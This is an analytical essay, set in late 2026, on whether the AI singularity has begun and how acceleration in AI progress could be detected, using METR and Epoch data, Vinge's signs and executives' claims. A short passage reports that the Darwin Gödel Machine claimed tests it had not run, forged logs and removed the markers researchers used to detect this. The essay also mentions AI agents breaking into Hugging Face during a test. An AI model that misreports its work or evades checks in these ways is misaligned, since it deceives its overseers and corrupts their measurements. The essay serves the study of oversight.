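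On 22 July he wrote, "We are in the Singularity," in reply to a list of AI feats that Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼马斯克豪言* reproduces. The list included the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, two results on problems associated with Paul Erdős, a large set of previously unknown security flaws that Anthropic had found with AI, and the attack on Hugging Face. About a week later he gave as his reason that AI "is already superhuman at many things". That was true, but computers were already superhuman at arithmetic and chess in the twentieth century, so meeting that standard can't show that something began in 2026.

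Elon Musk made the strongest claim in a post on 22 November. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) quotes it as "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". Musk was replying to a post about the Riemann hypothesis. Two days earlier, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis.

The proof looks solid. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations responsible for the Lean proof language and its main library certified it within about a day. But one proof, however important, doesn't show "superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, replied with an example that counts against the label: no car could yet drive itself in all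 conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice.

Other AI executives have made similar claims. In *Import AI 477*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) considers it evident that "we're in the early stages of the singularity". He told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting in Bangkok to expect rapid change. He based this on AI starting to work at the frontier of science, sometimes autonomously. AI probably already does this in mathematics, but Clark doesn't say what separates the early stages from the later ones. In November Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving". Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* points out that there is no agreed technical threshold for its arrival.

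Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the term, so he tried several definitions. He concluded that people can still switch AI off, haven't merged with machines, can still look ahead, and haven't built the machine that Good described. This is a fair way to test the claim. His argument that companies wouldn't be rehiring people if the singularity had arrived is weaker, because an intelligence explosion could start in one laboratory while other businesses were still hiring.

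Matteo Wong and Charlie Warzel ended their *Atlantic* article *The Singularity Is Not What It Seems* with the line "It's not God in the machine; it's us." Attributing AI's powers to people is a useful answer to talk of gods, but it doesn't settle whether progress is speeding up. Progress also sped up in the Industrial Revolution, which people caused.

### Vinge's advance signs

In 1993, Vinge predicted the signs people would see as the singularity approached. Most of them can be compared with what had happened by late 2026.

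| Sign | State of the evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Machines take over higher and higher levels of work | Largely visible in programming and mathematics, though people still set most goals |
| Technology causes lasting unemployment, and truly productive work falls to a shrinking elite | Unclear: American workers' share of output is at a record low, but it has been falling for decades and some large employers are hiring again |
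| Radical ideas become commonplace ever faster | Visible, but social media would have this effect without AI |
| Other creative people find, as science-fiction writers did, that they can't imagine far ahead | No good measurement |
| An unexpected event sets off the runaway | Many surprises, but no known runaway |

He also said that if the singularity were not going to happen, computer performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work that further improvement required. There would be a golden age of powerful hardware and then an end to progress. Processor clock speeds did stall in the mid-2000s, but performance didn't level off as he had described, because manufacturers kept raising the total by running more processors in parallel.

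These signs are hard to use as a test because Vinge thought some were already visible in 1993. He cited mathematical software and computer-aided design as examples of machines taking over skilled work. He also felt that new ideas by then took about eighteen months to become familiar, compared with decades in the 1960s, though he admitted he might just be losing his imagination with age. If a sign was present in both 1993 and 2026, we can't use it to work out which year the singularity began.

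Most of the signs would also appear if AI were an important but ordinary technology. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the singularity is under way, and that a particular sign has a 90% chance of appearing if it is and a 60% chance if it isn't. Seeing the sign multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises the probability to about 14%. More signs would raise it further, but they wouldn't each multiply the odds by 1.5, because many of them share a cause, automation.

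Vinge didn't expect any warning before the trigger. He thought it might surprise even the researchers, and imagined them protesting that they were "just tweaking some parameters". But a surprise alone is poor evidence that the trigger has come, because it can result from a badly set up test as well as from more capable AI. Both seem to have contributed to the Hugging Face break-in. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* quotes Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, who blamed the break-in on poor network security and argued that engineers routinely build isolated systems that prevent this.

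### The view from inside

Bostrom doubts that people would notice the singularity beginning. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports his comparison with someone falling into a black hole. The person crosses the event horizon and can never return, yet "everything still seems the same as before".

If crossing the event horizon feels like nothing, Altman could not have learned from using AI that humanity is already past it, as he claims. An astronaut could still calculate where a black hole's horizon is from its mass, which observers can measure from a safe distance. Nobody has an equivalent theory for AI, so nobody can calculate how much capability or investment would make the outcome irreversible. Hutter adds that escape may be possible in principle but not in practice, as when a spaceship near a black hole has engines too weak to get away. In 2012, he thought a singularity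 might already be unavoidable.

Bostrom's comparison applies to a point of no return, but not to every definition. People would notice if the economy doubled in a year. They could also see that machines had overtaken them at a task by giving people and machines the same test.

Bostrom sees only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems can't keep learning as they work. He compares using them to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it's "always their first day at the job". The University of Sydney also objects that AI can't yet learn as it works. However, a feedback loop doesn't need any single model to keep learning. If each model helps researchers train the next one, the improvement can pass from model to model.

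Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Live Science that people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight. He argues that every point on an exponential curve looks like the bend, so feeling that we are at a critical point isn't evidence that we are. Altman describes the same effect in his essay but still concludes that the takeoff has started. Their shared premise supports Seth's conclusion better than Altman's.

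Hindsight would help identify the start only if the growth rate itself changed, because a steady exponential curve has no special point for a historian to find. People could measure such a change without relying on how it feels, but they would need time to collect the data.

### The view from outside

Hutter distinguishes *insiders*, software minds that take part in an intelligence explosion, from *outsiders*, ordinary humans who watch it. Each would see something different, and possibly neither would see intelligence explode.

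Suppose a simulated society runs on computers that become a thousand times faster. If the minds and their simulated surroundings speed up together, a year of their lives takes under nine hours of real time but still feels like a year to them. They could notice the change only by looking at the outside world, which would seem to have slowed down. If the extra computing power is instead used to run more minds at the old speed, no individual becomes faster or smarter. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, but Hutter doesn't think this is certain.

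Outsiders would see activity speed up. For a while they could record it and study the recordings in slow motion, though they would fall further and further behind. Eventually they might be unable to distinguish the activity from noise. Hutter argues that intelligent systems have good reasons to compress their data, and perfectly compressed data looks random to anyone who doesn't know how to decode it.

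His conclusion that an intelligence explosion "might be unobservable" therefore applies mainly to its later stages. In his account, outsiders can follow the beginning. The growing delay would itself be a warning, and an observer could detect it by tracking how long people need to understand what AI systems produce in a day.

Something like this delay already exists. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to use AI to read most of the agents' transcripts. The Riemann proof is about 17 million lines long, and Alpöge released it before he had mastered all the mathematics around it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that computers had checked all 175,187 files by the following day. But Rubinstein's 265-page draft explanation for human readers still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. So mathematicians could tell almost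 immediately that the proof was correct, but they will need much longer to understand why.

People may also disagree in public about evidence that alarms many of them in private. Yudkowsky argued this in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), citing a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students were together, someone reported it in only 38% of the groups, because each saw the others staying calm. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving socially acceptable, and that no event before AGI will make it acceptable in the same way to act on alarm about AI.

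Yudkowsky added that even inventors can misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, but he and his brother flew two years later. The events of 2026 partly support Yudkowsky. Many prominent people raised the alarm, so they weren't afraid to look foolish, but no single event produced agreement. Musk saw the break-in as a sign of the singularity, while Crowcroft saw it as a badly configured test.

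### How long it takes to detect a change

Even observers with good data and no reason to stay quiet need time to see that growth has sped up. METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, is a realistic example. METR's January 2026 analysis estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, but 89 days since 2024.

Suppose that the horizon is 60 minutes on the day when the doubling time drops from 196 days to 89.

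| Days since the change | Horizon on the old trend | Horizon on the new trend | New ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 1 |
| 60 | 74 minutes | 96 minutes | 1.3 |
| 163 | 107 minutes | 214 minutes | 2 |
| 326 | 190 minutes | 760 minutes | 4 |

The two trends are one doubling apart after

1 ÷ (1/89 − 1/196) ≈ 163 days

If a reading can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, a single reading can't distinguish the trends before day 163. On day 60, a true horizon of 74 minutes could produce any reading from 37 to 148 minutes, so a reading of 96 minutes would not be surprising. On day 163, a reading of 214 minutes is at the top of the range that the old trend allows. A reading of half the true value would remain consistent with the old trend until day 326, when AI would be handling tasks four times as long as expected under the old trend.

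Averaging four readings on a logarithmic scale halves the error on that scale if their errors are independent, so the trends separate after about 82 days instead of 163. But errors that all the readings share, such as a bad estimate of how long a task takes people, don't average out. The number of readings is also limited by how often companies release new models. Shivam cites an analysis in *Forbes* which found that Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, then 186 days and 73 days to the next two frontier models, and about 60 days on average during 2026. A company that releases a model every 60 days provides one or two new readings in 82 days.

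Shrinking gaps between releases are weak evidence of acceleration, even though the dates are public. A company can split one large improvement into three small releases, and version numbers are partly a marketing decision.

Mild accelerations take the longest to detect. If the doubling time fell from 196 days to 150, the new trend would take about 640 days to get one doubling ahead of the old one. If it fell to 20 days, this would take about 22 days. Observers with access to the data would notice a sudden explosion quickly, though they might have little time to respond. A slow acceleration would leave more time, but they could spend much of it arguing about whether anything had changed.

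A speed-up in the Epoch Capabilities Index took a long time to detect. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score had been rising about 90% faster since April 2024, at roughly 15 points a year compared with about 8 before. Over those 20 months, the new rate added about 25 points, while the old rate would have added 13.

Someone who accepted weaker evidence might have found the change sooner. If leading models typically score within 3 points of the trend, the gap between the two trends reaches 3 points after about five months. But a single good model could also produce a 3-point gap, so a careful observer would wait for several more models.

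Altman's essay appeared 14 months after the estimated change and six months before the end of the data that confirmed it. So he could have been right that progress had sped up, even though the index couldn't yet show it. But the index doesn't show the cause, and a better training method could raise the rate once without any feedback loop. In Epoch's later data, which run to September 2026, the index rose about 14 points a year from September 2024. The rate seems to have risen once and then stayed roughly constant, whereas a loop that was speeding itself up should have raised it again. This evidence is limited because a point on the index isn't a natural unit of ability, and the same gain could be harder at some levels than at others.

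### Why the data may mislead

Tests can hide an acceleration when AI gets close to full marks. Suppose a system scores 96%. If its error rate halves every six months, it will score 98% six months later. If progress is twice as fast, so that the error rate halves every three months, it will score 99%. The difference is one percentage point, which a few wrong entries in the answer key could conceal. METR has the same problem with its time horizons, which become unreliable above 16 hours.

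AI systems can also interfere with the measurements. Kahn reports that the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes claimed to have run tests it had not run, and forged logs to support the claim. When the researchers rewarded it for doing this less often, it sometimes removed the markers they were using to detect the false claims. They could see this because they had a record of every change, and the agent couldn't alter that record. Without it, they might have reported an improvement that hadn't happened.

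Much of the best evidence also comes from companies that benefit from appearing to lead, and they choose what to measure and when to publish. Alpöge found the proof late on 15 November and, according to Mint, asked Anthropic's chief executive for permission to announce it, because the company was about to make news with its stock-market debut. The announcement came only five days later, but outsiders could not have shortened the delay.

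Once the proof was public, Anthropic's stake in it hardly mattered. Rubinstein published the scripts for his checks so that anyone could repeat them. Outsiders cannot check a survey of how productive the company's staff feel, or a count of the tasks that Claude leads, in the same way. Results that outsiders can verify are therefore better evidence than internal statistics, but they show more about what AI can do than about how fast AI research is going.

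People also change their definitions after seeing the results. Between early 2026 and November, Musk went from the "very early stages" of the singularity to "unequivocal" superintelligence without naming a threshold for either. Sceptics can instead raise their standards. Researchers have claimed for years that AI passes the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince a person that it is human. Seth now calls it "a test of human gullibility rather than machine intelligence", and notes that the standard for convincing people keeps moving. He is probably right about the test, but if people reject each test only after a machine passes it, no result could persuade them.

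### How people could find out sooner

One proposal is to let independent evaluators work inside AI companies. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed his company to it, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. METR's 11 weeks of access to Anthropic show some of the benefits. Evaluators inside a company can see models before they are released and test many intermediate versions, which gives them more data for detecting a change. But they need the company's permission to publish what they find, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence.

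Another option is to fix thresholds in advance, so that nobody can adjust the definition to suit the result. Anthropic's threshold for a doubling in the pace of progress is an example, but METR's estimate of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, shows that a threshold also needs a rule for handling uncertainty. A rule that acts whenever the interval includes a doubling would have triggered. A rule based on the central estimate would not have, nor would one that requires the whole interval to be above 2. A company could therefore get the answer it prefers by choosing the rule after seeing the data.

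The choice also determines which mistakes are more likely. A sensitive rule detects real changes earlier but gives more false alarms, especially if it covers many measures. With 12 independent indicators, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is 46%. Requiring two or three indicators to agree would make false alarms less likely but would delay detection.

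Bets have some of the same advantages. Neither Marcus nor Brundage can change their list of ten tasks or the deadline to suit himself, though they may still disagree about whether a particular book deserves a Pulitzer Prize.

Businesses could also set their own tests. In The Week, the technology executive Robert Szczerba says owners should ask how much their AI systems can already do unsupervised, and how they would know if autonomy was outpacing the company's controls. To answer the second question, a company could record how long its agents work between human checks and how long its staff take to discover a serious mistake. If the time between checks rose from one hour to eight while staff still took two days to find mistakes, the agents could do more between checks with no improvement in oversight.

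Early detection is useful only if someone can act on it. In July 2026, more than 1,100 researchers at AI companies asked governments to prepare, but not yet use, ways of slowing AI development in case automated research began to compound faster than institutions could follow, according to Shivam. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, explained that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Companies might agree that a threshold mattered and still keep going after crossing it, each waiting for the others to stop. A government that prepared such powers would also have to decide who measures whether the threshold has been crossed and how certain the result must be, because in the example above, waiting for an unambiguous result could take most of a year.
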